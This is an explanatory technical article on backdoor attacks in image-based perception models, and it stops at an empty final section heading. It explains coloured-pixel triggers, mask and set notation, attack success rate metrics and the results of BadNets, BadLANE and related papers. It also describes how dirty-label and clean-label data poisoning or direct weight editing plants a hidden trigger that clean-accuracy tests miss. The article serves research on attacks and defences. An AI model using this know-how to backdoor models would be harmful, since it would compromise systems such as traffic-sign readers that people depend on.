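# Backdoor triggers made of coloured pixels, and their effect on image-based perception models

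## What a backdoor is and how its success is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. Research on backdoors began with image models. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained networks that passed ordinary accuracy tests but gave a wrong answer chosen by the attacker whenever a few bright pixels or a small coloured square appeared in the picture. Later work has produced subtler triggers, including faint overlays, slight warps of the whole image and everyday objects such as sunglasses. Patterns of coloured pixels remain the simplest kind, and researchers still use them as a baseline when they test new attacks and defences.

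### Pixels, models and triggers

A digital colour image is a grid of small squares called pixels. Each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue, so (255, 255, 0) is pure yellow and (0, 0, 0) is black. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used research dataset, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which makes each one a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

A perception model is a function that turns an image into a description of the scene. A classifier computes a score for each possible class and labels the whole image with the highest-scoring class. An object detector returns labelled boxes, a segmentation model returns a mask that assigns every pixel to a class, and a lane detector returns lines. The model has many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the model's outputs on many labelled images with the correct labels and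 changes the weights step by step to reduce the error.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier recognises stop signs and speed-limit signs as reliably as any other classifier, but its output changes from "stop" to "speed limit" when somebody puts a small yellow square on a stop sign. Gu and colleagues built a model that did this. The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. The square does not resemble a speed-limit sign, and a human driver would still see a stop sign. The model links the square to the label only because an attacker put that link into its weights.

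Let f be the model, x an image, y its true label, T(x) the same image with the trigger added, and t the target label. The attacker wants f(x) = y on clean images and f(T(x)) = t on triggered ones. Some backdoors have no single target label. An untargeted backdoor only has to make the label wrong. One of the attacks in *BadNets* raised the predicted label of each triggered handwritten digit by one, so a 3 was classified as a 4.

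### The difference from an adversarial example

An adversarial example can look much like a backdoor attack from outside. It is an image that somebody has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong, but the model itself has not been tampered with. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) changed one pixel of a natural image and measured how often an existing network then gave a different class. One of the backdoor triggers in *BadNets* (2017) was also a single pixel, a bright one in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit.

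The one-pixel attack exploits weaknesses the network already has, and its evaluation had to count the images that no one-pixel change could move into another class. The backdoor attacker chose the corner pixel before training. When Gu and colleagues trained networks to label one chosen digit as another, at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not get the false label.

Backdoors and adversarial inputs differ in where the weakness comes from. An attacker plants a backdoor in the model, while adversarial inputs exploit flaws in an honest network. Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models". Both kinds of attack can work on many images, since researchers had already found single perturbations that fool an honest network on many different images. But an attacker who relies on such bugs has to search for patterns that work, whereas one who plants a backdoor can pick almost any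 pattern, including one that would arouse no suspicion on a street.

To have that freedom, the attacker must influence the training and later also get the trigger into an input. For this reason, the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places backdoors across two stages, while it places adversarial examples at the deployment stage. Usage varies, however. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes some methods that add a pattern at test time without access to training. NIST's division would put these with adversarial examples.

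### Who could plant one

The least powerful attacker is someone who contributes training data. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, assume an attacker who can alter a small part of a dataset, including its labels, but does not know the training algorithm or the model the victim will use. They consider this realistic because large image collections come from many untrusted sources and human inspection can miss bad samples.

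An outside trainer can do far more. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design and a dataset to a company with enough computing power and receives the trained weights. The trainer can add images, change the training settings or write weights by hand. The result only has to fit the user's design and reach the accuracy the user demands on test images that the trainer has no access to.

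The publisher of a pretrained model can also plant a backdoor. Users download such a model and adapt it to their own task with a short round of further training. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular repository at the time, it held 39 models. Twenty-two of its linked entries gave no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a downloaded file. Another model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch.

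Far more models are publicly available now. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. These were language-model files with hidden malware or tampered prompt templates. A trained backdoor is harder to spot in a file because it consists of ordinary-looking weights, so the scan does not show how many published models contain one. *BadBone* (2026) shows that backdoors can reach users through current pretrained vision models. It plants them in backbones, the general-purpose networks on which users build their own classifiers.

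The evidence on pixel triggers comes from models that researchers backdoored themselves, so it does not show how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory. NIST lists several documented poisonings of working systems: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. All three kept learning from new public input after release, and none was an image model with a trigger.

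### Why a test on clean images misses it

A careful user tests a new model on held-out images, which are labelled images not used in training, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. If none of those images contains the trigger, the accuracy does not measure how the model behaves on images that do. Two models can therefore give the same answers on 10,000 test images but different answers on every one of them once a yellow square is added to the corner.

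Gu and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. Across 90 networks with a single-pixel backdoor, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and for some it was 0.05 points lower. They had checked that the bottom right corner is dark in every clean image, so the test set could not set off the backdoor by accident. They concluded that validation "alone is *not* sufficient" to detect the attack.

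Even a somewhat larger loss of accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the user has no version of the model trained without the backdoor to compare it with. *BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), reports that the accuracy of models trained without a backdoor on CIFAR-10 ranged from 92.09% to 96.56%, depending on the network design. A one-point drop caused by a backdoor would be hard to distinguish from that variation. NIST points out that cruder forms of poisoning, which damage a model's overall performance, usually show up in standard accuracy figures.

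Guessing the trigger is also hopeless. A three-by-three-pixel patch has 27 colour values, three per pixel, which allow about 10^65 colourings, not counting the patch's possible positions in the image.

### Poisoned training data

The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker puts images with the trigger into the training set. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of training images. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The calculation varies between papers. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the original set, so their 10% means ten extra images for every hundred originals, or about 9.1% of the enlarged set.

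In dirty-label poisoning, as *NT-ML* (2025) describes it, the attacker picks some training images at random, adds the trigger and changes their labels to the target. For the traffic-sign model, this produces photographs of stop signs with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit". Anyone who compares such a picture with its label can see the mistake.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their correct labels unchanged. For example, a speed-limit sign with a yellow square keeps the label "speed limit". *HalluProbe* (2026) observes that methods that search for wrong or unusual labels are much less useful against it. Clean-label poisoning also suits an attacker who can submit images but cannot control how others label them.

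Clean-label poisoning usually produces a weaker backdoor, probably because the model can learn the label from the sign itself and so relies less on the square. According to NIST's taxonomy, clean-label attacks therefore typically need more poisoned samples. This no longer holds as a general rule. *Checkerboard* (2026) poisoned only 20 clean-label images on CIFAR-10, or 0.04% of the training set, and the model then assigned the target label to 93.04% of triggered test images and classified 94.43% of clean images correctly. Both figures are averages over the ten possible target classes. On IN-100, which has 100 classes, it used 520 images and reached an attack success rate of 82.92%.

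Poisoning rates for the two methods may also be shares of different totals. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 50% for clean-label attacks and 5% for the others. With ten classes of equal size, only a tenth of the images belong to the target class, so the 50% is presumably a share of that class. On CIFAR-10, both rates would then mean poisoning 2,500 images.

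### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that receive their true label. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the target label, counted over images whose true label is something else. In the notation above, with P for the probability over test images and the bar for "given that":

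clean accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

ASR = P[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

An attacker wants both clean accuracy and attack success rate to be high. Suppose a model correctly labels 940 of 1,000 clean test images, giving a clean accuracy of 94.0%. The tester then adds the trigger to all 1,000 images, and the model gives 970 of them the target label. The attack success rate would be 97.0% if none of the images belonged to the target class.

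Usually some of the test images already show the target class. With ten equal classes, 100 of the 1,000 images do, and classifying a speed-limit sign as "speed limit" doesn't show that the trigger worked. If all 100 are among the 970 images classified as the target class, the trigger has changed the outcome for at most 870 of the other 900, and the success rate is 96.7%.

The correction matters much more when the backdoor is weak or absent than it does here. Suppose a model without a backdoor ignores the yellow square and has the same 94% accuracy, with its errors spread evenly over the classes. It gives the target label to 94 of the 100 images that belong to the target class and to about 6 of the others by mistake.

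| Images counted | Backdoored model | Honest model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 970 / 1,000 = 97.0% | 100 / 1,000 = 10.0% |
| The 900 outside the target class | 870 / 900 = 96.7% | 6 / 900 = 0.7% |

If the success rate includes images that already belong to the target class, a model with no backdoor appears to have one that works about a tenth of the time when there are ten classes, and about half the time when there are two. Xu and colleagues leave these images out, which is why they can report that their defence reduces the rate to below 1% on CIFAR-10. With those images included, even a perfect defence would leave the rate near 10%.

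*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) applies the same rule to text classifiers, and *DETOUR* (2026) applies it to object detectors, excluding objects that already belonged to the target class. But the formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues uses the whole test set, so a low published rate means little unless the reader knows which images were counted.

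Studies of defences often also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their true label. Wu and colleagues note that the sum of this and the attack success rate cannot exceed 100%. This holds only if target-class images are excluded. Otherwise, the 100 speed-limit signs in the example would count both as successes for the attacker and as correct answers, and the sum would be at least 107%.

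For an untargeted backdoor, which has no target label, *BadBone* reports the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies. A clean model, one without a backdoor, also makes mistakes, and a sticker may cover part of the sign, so the fair comparison is with a clean model on the same triggered images. Detectors and segmentation models need their own definitions of a successful attack, such as a missing box or a wrong mask. For lane detectors, the measure is how closely the predicted line follows the one the attacker wanted.

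## The trigger written as a set of coloured pixels

To describe the yellow square on the stop sign, one has to state which pixels it covers and what colour they take. Two papers on lane detectors turn this into a formal definition. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, write the trigger as

T = { q[(w, h), c] : (w, h) ∈ R, c ∈ C }

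Here q[(w, h), c] is a pixel in column w and row h with colour c. R is the trigger region, the set of positions the trigger may occupy, and C is the set of colours its pixels may take. T is the trigger alone, whereas T(x) in the previous section was a whole image with the trigger added. For the yellow square, R contains the positions under the square and C contains only (255, 255, 0).

Liao and colleagues, whose attack is called DBALD, took this definition from *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The attack in that paper, BadLANE, uses triggers that imitate mud splashes on the road or the camera lens. The two versions of the definition look alike but define different things.

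### Every colour at every position

A set written in this way contains every combination that meets the conditions after the colon. The 2025 formula has only two conditions, one on the position and one on the colour, so read literally, it pairs every position with every colour. A region of 900 positions and a set of ten browns would give 9,000 coloured pixels, ten at each position. No image can show that, because each pixel has only one colour. The formula therefore describes a real pattern only when C contains a single colour, as it does for the yellow square. Liao and colleagues presumably mean that each position takes one colour from C, but their formula doesn't include that choice.

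The 2024 version does:

t = { pᵢ[(wᵢ, hᵢ), cᵢ] : (wᵢ, hᵢ) ∈ G(w, h), cᵢ ∈ C }, for i = 1, …, k, where (wᵢ, hᵢ) ≠ (wⱼ, hⱼ) whenever i ≠ j

The trigger now consists of k numbered pixels, each with a position and a colour. The last condition requires the positions to be distinct, so each chosen position has exactly one colour, though different pixels may have the same colour. The trigger is therefore a function from the chosen positions to the colour set.

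G is a mask generator, a program that produces an irregular region inside a rectangle w pixels wide and h pixels high. It joins random line segments into a shape with a ragged outline and then deletes some of the points inside, which leaves a scatter of pixels with no fixed form. For the colours, Zhang and colleagues collected pictures of mud from the internet and the real world and kept every pixel value that passed a test for brownness:

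C = { (r, g, b) ∈ M : IsBrown(r, g, b) }

where M is the mud collection. The result is a long list of browns.

Liao and colleagues call C the "color space", but Zhang and colleagues' own term, "color set", is the accurate one. A colour space is a coordinate system for colours, such as RGB, which can represent 256³, or about 16.8 million, colours. C is a selection of these colours. If C were the whole of RGB, any colours in region R would count as the trigger, and the second half of the definition would restrict nothing. Changing the coordinate system does not change which colours are in C. For example, the brown with RGB values (139, 69, 19) is still the same colour when it is given different values in YUV, which separates brightness from colour.

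### The same trigger as a mask and a pattern

Much of the research on backdoors uses a different notation:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

The clean image is x and the triggered image is x′. The mask m is a grid with a 1 wherever the trigger replaces a pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern t is a grid of replacement colours (in this formula t is not the target label). The sign ⊙ means multiplying each entry of one grid by the matching entry of the other. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) write in *UNICORN* that most programs that search models for hidden triggers assume this form.

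This example uses a grey patch of road, 4 pixels wide and 4 high, and a trigger of three brown pixels. Two have the colour (139, 69, 19) and one is a darker brown, (101, 67, 33). The grids below show only the red values.

```
        x                  m                t                    x'
120 122 125 130         0 0 0 0       0   0   0   0      120 122 125 130
118 121 124 128         0 1 0 0       0 139   0   0      118 139 124 128
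115 119 122 126         0 0 0 1       0   0   0 101      115 119 122 101
110 114 118 121         0 0 1 0       0   0 139   0      110 114 139 121
```

In the top left corner the mask is 0, so the formula gives (1 − 0) × 120 + 0 × 0 = 120 and the pixel stays the same. In column 2, row 2, the mask is 1, so the result is (1 − 1) × 121 + 1 × 139 = 139. The same calculation and mask apply to the green and blue values, which are 69 and 19 for the lighter brown and 67 and 33 for the darker one. Where the mask is 0, the entries of t have no effect.

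In set notation, with the column first and the row second, the same trigger is

{ p₁[(2, 2), (139, 69, 19)], p₂[(4, 3), (101, 67, 33)], p₃[(3, 4), (139, 69, 19)] }

The 1s in the mask mark the positions, and the pattern gives the colours at those positions. Every trigger that satisfies the 2024 definition can be written this way. The 2025 formula, taken literally, can be written this way only if C has one colour, because the pattern can hold only one colour at each position.

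### One trigger or a family of triggers

A region, a palette and a number of pixels describe a family of triggers, rather than the single fixed trigger described by a mask and a pattern with the numbers filled in. In the small image, there are 560 ways to choose three of the sixteen positions, and with two browns there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to colour each choice. The family therefore has 560 × 8 = 4,480 triggers, including the one above.

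The square in *BadNets* is a fixed trigger, the same in every poisoned image. In BadLANE, the trigger varies because Zhang and colleagues generate a new pattern for each image and put it in a random place. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a notation for varying triggers, with one set of possible patterns and another of possible locations. The backdoored model has to give the target label for any of these patterns at any of these locations. A fixed trigger is the special case in which each set has one member.

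Salem and colleagues' simplest attack draws the pattern's colour values at random from the full range and restricts only where the pattern can appear. This works for a single target label. With several, random colours cannot indicate which label the attacker wants, so they reserve separate locations for each label, and the pattern's position determines the output.

A family of triggers is also harder to neutralise. Salem and colleagues point out that a defender who obtains a single image with a fixed trigger can cut the trigger out, paste it onto other images and retrain the model on them. If the trigger belongs to a family, the defender gets only one member of that family from the image.

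A family does not need a palette. *DETOUR*, an attack on object detectors, uses photographs of a mug as the trigger, and its mask depends on the mug's position, its scale and the camera angle. The paper also distinguishes the locations where the attacker inserts the trigger during training from those where it appears when somebody activates the backdoor. The set definition uses a single R for both. It also does not distinguish the palettes and shapes used in training from those that later activate the backdoor. BadLANE's backdoor, for example, also responds to pictures of real mud that were not in the training data.

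### Nine hundred pixels in two arrangements

Zhang and colleagues made every trigger in their comparison 900 pixels in size, and Liao and colleagues did the same for the older attacks they compared with their own. A trigger of this size covers about 0.1% of a 1280 × 720 image. The *BadNets* version is a white 30 × 30 square in the bottom right corner. The BadLANE version consists of brown pixels scattered at random inside a 100 × 100 box, which can be anywhere in the image.

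The square in the corner has only one possible set of positions. If it could move, its top left pixel could be in any of 1,251 columns and 691 rows, which gives 864,441 sets. With the box held still, the scattered pixels can fill any 900 of its 10,000 positions, which gives about 10^1312 sets. The box can be in 1,181 × 621 = 733,401 places. Multiplying the two gives just under 10^1318, which is an upper limit because some sets fit into more than one box.

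| | 30 × 30 square | 900 pixels in a 100 × 100 box |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| Share of the box that the trigger fills | 100% | 9% |
| Sets of positions, in a fixed place | 1 | about 10^1312 |
| Sets of positions, in any place | 864,441 | at most about 10^1318 |

If each pixel can be either of two browns, each set of positions can be coloured in 2^900 ways, or about 10^271. With 29 or more browns, there are more ways to colour the pixels than to place them within the box.

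A model cannot learn such a family by memorising its members. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of their 3,626 training images, or about 363. Even if each carried a different pattern, these would be a negligible fraction of the family. To respond to new members, the model has to learn a feature they share, such as many brown pixels close together. Zhang and colleagues say they want the backdoor to activate whenever the image contains enough brown pixels, whatever their arrangement.

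The two arrangements also differ locally. In the square, 784 of the 900 pixels have trigger pixels as all eight neighbours. In a random scatter that fills 9% of its box, trigger pixels have on average fewer than one other trigger pixel among their eight neighbours, and nearly half have none, so the scatter is closer to coloured noise than to a solid patch.

The triggers are the same size, but they differ in colour and in whether they move, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of arrangement. Zhang and colleagues removed the colour difference in a further experiment by making the solid square brown too. The square still had a fixed position in training while the scattered pixels did not, so an advantage for the scattered trigger could come from its shape, its varying position or both.

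### Partly transparent triggers

So far the trigger has replaced the pixels beneath it completely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced triggers that let the image show through. They mixed a pattern k into an image x with a blend ratio α between 0 and 1:

x′ = α × k + (1 − α) × x

In one experiment the pattern was a cartoon cat spread over the whole picture. In another it was a pair of sunglasses, mixed in only at the pixels the sunglasses covered. Chen and colleagues also use the letter R, but their R(k) is the fully transparent part of the pattern, where the image stays unchanged, which is the opposite of a trigger region.

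*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) puts a mask, a pattern p and a blend ratio into one formula:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + (1 − α) × (x ⊙ m) + α × (m ⊙ p)

Its three terms are the untouched part of the image, the part that shows through the trigger, and the trigger itself. Collecting the terms in x gives x′ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ p. This is the ordinary mask-and-pattern formula with α in the mask instead of 1. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) allows a different value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and colour channel.

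For a transparent trigger, the palette C is the set of colours the attacker mixes into the image, and the triggered image may contain none of them. In the small image, the pixel in column 2, row 2 has a red value of 121, and the trigger's red value there is 139. With α = 0.2, the mixed value is 0.2 × 139 + 0.8 × 121 = 124.6, which rounds to 125. On a darker road with a red value of 60, the same trigger would give 75.8, which rounds to 76.

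The blend ratio can also differ between training and use. In one of their face-recognition experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a model on images with faint sunglasses blended in (α = 0.2), then activated the backdoor with opaque ones.

*DETOUR* adds the pattern to the image instead of mixing the two: x′ = x + m ⊙ t. Here too, the final colour depends on the background.

### Location and appearance

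Li and colleagues describe a trigger by its location and appearance. They draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel the trigger affects, which they call the minimum covering box. The trigger's location is the position of the box's bottom-right pixel. Its appearance is the colours and arrangement of the affected pixels within the box.

In the small image, the box spans columns 2 to 4 and rows 2 to 4, so the location is column 4, row 4. The trigger does not change that pixel, which is only a reference point. Moving all three brown pixels one column to the left changes only the location, and painting them green changes only the appearance. Shape and size count as part of the appearance.

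The split suits solid patches better than scattered pixels. If the dark brown pixel at the right edge disappears, the box shrinks by one column and the location becomes column 3, although the other two pixels have not moved. In a scatter of 900 pixels, a few outlying ones determine the trigger's location. The position of the 100 × 100 box the attacker used to generate the pattern is a more stable description, but nobody can identify it with certainty from the image.

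A researcher can vary a trigger's position or its pixel values while holding the other constant. Li and colleagues did this in 2020 with a 3 × 3 square of black and grey pixels on CIFAR-10. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced it sharply, but brightening them had no effect. A camera can change both properties at once. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), the same group photographed printed images from different distances, and the fixed trigger stopped working unless training had included shifted and resized versions of it.

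Any written definition of the trigger can cover fewer patterns than the finished model responds to, because R and C record only what the attacker put into the training images. In the experiment with the brighter pixels, the palette contained black and one grey, yet the backdoor also responded to lighter greys. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found patterns that look quite different from the original trigger and still activate the same backdoor. They computed a separate pattern for each image and steered the search towards the internal change that the original trigger causes in the network.

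Their own definition is based on effect. A trigger is any function that changes images only slightly and makes the model give the target label with high probability. Under this definition, the same yellow square can be a trigger for one model and not for another, whereas the set definition describes the pattern whether or not any model responds to it. The effect-based definition has problems too. "Slightly" depends on how one measures the change. An opaque white square, for example, alters very few pixels but can alter each by almost the full range. The definition also does not mention training, so it would include adversarial perturbations that make a network without a backdoor misclassify most images.

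### Masks and patterns in another space

Some triggers have no fixed pixel colours but become simple after a change of coordinates. Wang and colleagues use this to extend the mask-and-pattern formula. They transform the image with an invertible function φ, apply the mask and pattern there, and transform the result back:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t )

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary formula.

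Two neighbouring pixels illustrate what the transformation adds. Let φ replace their values a and b by the average (a + b)/2 and the difference a − b. The pair 120 and 122 becomes an average of 121 and a difference of −2. Suppose the mask selects only the difference and the pattern sets it to 10. Transforming back gives 126 and 116. The same trigger turns the pair 60 and 64 into 67 and 57. Both pairs now have a difference of 10, but their pixel values are different, so the extended formula can describe with one number a trigger that a list of positions and colours cannot express.

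Wang and colleagues sort known attacks by the space in which the trigger is simple. Coloured patches and blended images belong to pixel space. Instagram-style photo filters belong to what they call signal space, warped images to feature space, and images with coarser pixel values to numerical space. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses only two groups: simple patterns in the input and complex transformations of it.

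The extended formula is less general than the classification suggests. With a mask of zeros and ones, adding the trigger a second time changes nothing, whatever φ is, because the selected values already equal the pattern. But warping an image twice generally distorts it more than warping it once, and many filters also have a stronger effect when repeated. The formula can therefore match such triggers exactly only if the mask has intermediate values; otherwise it can only approximate them. An approximation is enough for Wang and colleagues, because they use the formula to search for triggers and use neural networks in place of φ and its inverse.

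### What the set of pixels leaves out

In a warping attack, the trigger is a slight distortion of the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a fixed grid of small displacements to determine which point of the original image each new pixel takes its value from. Shifting the top row of the small image by half a pixel changes its first three values to 121, 123.5 and 127.5. A row of identical pixels would not change. Both the affected positions and the new colours depend on the image, so the trigger has no R smaller than the whole image and no C.

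Even when the trigger is a warp, a model may treat it as a pixel pattern. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the usual way learned pixel-level traces of the warp instead of the warp itself. To prevent this, they added correctly labelled images with other warps to the training data.

The definition also excludes shifts in the colour of a whole image, for a similar reason. Raising every red value by 20 turns 120 into 140 and 60 into 80. The change is the same for every pixel, but the final colour varies, and the definition specifies only final colours.

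A third group consists of triggers that depend on the image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) contrasts them with the usual kind, which is the same for all images. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a trigger that mixes a fixed grey with the average colour of the area it will cover, then adds a texture that is the same in every image. If the mix were half and half, a grey of 128 would become 94 on a background of 60 and 164 on a background of 200, so a palette chosen in advance can't describe the resulting colours.

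BadLANE's scattered pixels also vary from image to image, but they are not image-dependent in this sense, because the generator draws them from the same family whatever the picture shows. In the full attack, however, most poisoned images carry a trigger that a neural network computes from the clean image to include the effects of weather and light. Only a small share contain the scattered brown pixels, and simulated sun, shadow or rain may have altered the colours of those pixels. The 2024 formula therefore describes the pixels the attack starts from better than it describes most of the poisoned images.

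DBALD is further still from the definition that Liao and colleagues adopt. They give an image-editing model a mask of 40 × 40 pixels and a short instruction to add some mud or a small traffic cone. The mask is a region R of 1,600 positions, chosen separately for each image, but there is no palette, because the editing model picks colours that suit the scene. Pixels outside the mask can also change a little, because the editing process alternates between steps confined to the mask and steps that run over the whole image. Liao and colleagues added two penalties to keep the lane markings and the surroundings close to the original.

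For any change to an image, including a warp, one could compare the edited image with the clean one and write the pixels that differ as a set. But one can't use a list made after the edit to predict what the trigger will look like in the next image. To keep their triggers alike, Liao and colleagues use LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. A new trigger has to score below 0.15 against the earlier triggers and above 0.15 against harmless objects that resemble those triggers.

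## How training links the pixels to a wrong output and keeps clean accuracy

Training adds up the model's errors on all the examples in the training set, clean and poisoned alike. The error on one example is its loss, which is small when the model gives the example's label a high probability. In their 2023 comparison of triggers, Abad and colleagues describe training on a poisoned dataset as a search for the weights that minimise the sum of two parts. In the notation used so far, with L for the loss, this is

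Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + Σⱼ L( f(T(xⱼ)), t )

where i runs over the clean images and j over the poisoned ones.

A few poisoned images can account for much of the training loss. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are stop signs with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit". A model that ignores the square might give that label a probability of 0.1%. Under the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability), each of these images then adds 6.9, or about 3,450 in total. If the 49,500 clean images have an average loss of 0.05, they add 2,475. The poisoned images are 1% of the training set but produce more than half of the total loss, and the model can remove most of that loss by responding to the square.

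The two parts conflict only where they require different outputs for the same image. A stop sign with a yellow square is a different image from one without it, so a sufficiently flexible function can fit both labels. Gu and colleagues pictured this as two networks side by side, one for the ordinary task and one for the false labels, with a third that checks for the trigger and chooses between them. An attacker usually cannot add networks to the user's design, so Gu and colleagues asked whether the standard network alone could do all three jobs.

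*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a "memorization capacity", which measures how much room a class of models has to learn a second classifier on top of the first. It proves that a successful backdoor attack of the kind it defines exists exactly when this capacity is above zero for the triggered images. The theorem does not describe how training finds the weights, but a very simple model can show this.

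### A corner pixel in a linear model

A linear model has one weight for each pixel. It multiplies every pixel's value by its weight and adds up the products:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_c x_c

Suppose a model multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". If a corner pixel x_c is 0 in every clean image, its weight w_c has no effect on any clean output, because w_c × 0 is always 0. But if a stop sign has a score of −3 and w_c is 8, setting x_c to 1 raises the score to −3 + 8 = 5, and the output becomes "speed limit".

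Training produces such a weight because each image changes each weight in proportion to the matching pixel's value. Clean images have a 0 in the corner, so they don't change w_c. Poisoned images have a 1 there and the label "speed limit", so each one increases w_c.

The poisoned images also contain stop signs, so at first they push the weights of the sign's pixels in the wrong direction. With the usual loss, the push is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the other label. For a poisoned image, that probability is 95% at a score of −3 but only 0.7% at a score of 5. Once the corner weight is large enough to give the poisoned images a high score, they hardly change the rest of the model.

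*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proved a stricter version of this. The attack adds a single poisoned example that lies entirely in a direction where the clean data have no component. For images with a dark corner, this would be a black picture with only the corner pixel lit. The best linear model then consists of two separate parts, one fitted to the clean data and one to the poisoned example, and it gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as a model trained without that example.

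The theorem does not quite cover the stop signs, because a poisoned photograph contains a sign as well as a trigger. The attacker in the proof can also make the pattern as strong as necessary, but a real pixel's value cannot exceed 255.

### When clean images contain the trigger's colours

If the corner pixel is sometimes lit in clean images, changing its weight also changes the model's scores on those images. For example, a bright patch of sky in the corner of a clean stop sign image adds the same 8 points to the wrong output's score as the trigger does.

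With a one-pixel trigger, a more powerful network would not help much. Suppose the training set has 100 clean stop signs with a lit corner pixel and 500 poisoned ones labelled "speed limit". No general feature distinguishes the two groups, so the loss is lowest when the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 500/600, or 83%, on all of them. The backdoor works, but clean stop signs with a lit corner pixel get the wrong label. With 500 clean signs and 100 poisoned ones, the probability drops to 17% and the backdoor fails.

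A trigger made of several pixels is less likely to occur by accident, but a linear model still responds to parts of it. The model adds up the pixels' contributions, so an image with half of the trigger gets half of the shift. A neural network can avoid this by applying a threshold. For example, one unit might add up the values of four corner pixels, each between 0 and 1, subtract 3, and output zero if the result is negative. It outputs 1 when all four pixels are fully lit and 0 when any of them is dark.

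Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built trigger detectors into a network's design in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. Their first detector responded to a small white block, but white areas in clean images could also set it off. Their second required both black and white pixels in the same small region, and the network's clean accuracy improved. They also found that if a detector responds to too many clean images during training, the other weights can learn to cancel its effect.

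A black square in the black corner of a handwritten-digit image leaves the image unchanged, so the poisoned examples are just digits with wrong labels. Consistent with this, Abad and colleagues found low attack success rates for black triggers in the corners of such images.

### The digit experiments in *BadNets*

Gu and colleagues chose a corner that was dark in every clean digit, so their setup is close to the linear example. They used a standard network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers. Without a backdoor, it classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. They tried both a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels in that corner.

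The 90 single-pixel networks covered every pair of a true digit and a false label, and their clean error stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the honestly trained network's. The attack was least successful at getting 1s labelled as 5s, where it failed on 0.09% of the triggered images, which is one of the roughly 1,100 images of the digit 1 in the test set.

The all-to-all attack raised each triggered digit's label by one. The network still has to recognise the digit, so it can't just link the trigger to one output. Its average error against the attacker's labels was 0.56%, close to the 0.50% ordinary error of a network trained without the backdoor, as one would expect if most of the remaining mistakes were misread digits. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the other network's.

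Gu and colleagues found some first-layer filters that seemed to serve only to detect the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, perhaps because the signs and their stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. In those networks, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

They tested these neurons in a network retrained on Swedish signs. Multiplying the neurons' input weights by 20 cut accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, so the neurons carried the trigger's signal. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which suggests that the backdoor was not fully separate from the ordinary task.

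An attacker can also create such a link without poisoned data, by editing the model's weights directly. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reported planting image backdoors in vision-language models this way, with little or no loss of clean performance.

### Clean accuracy in other networks

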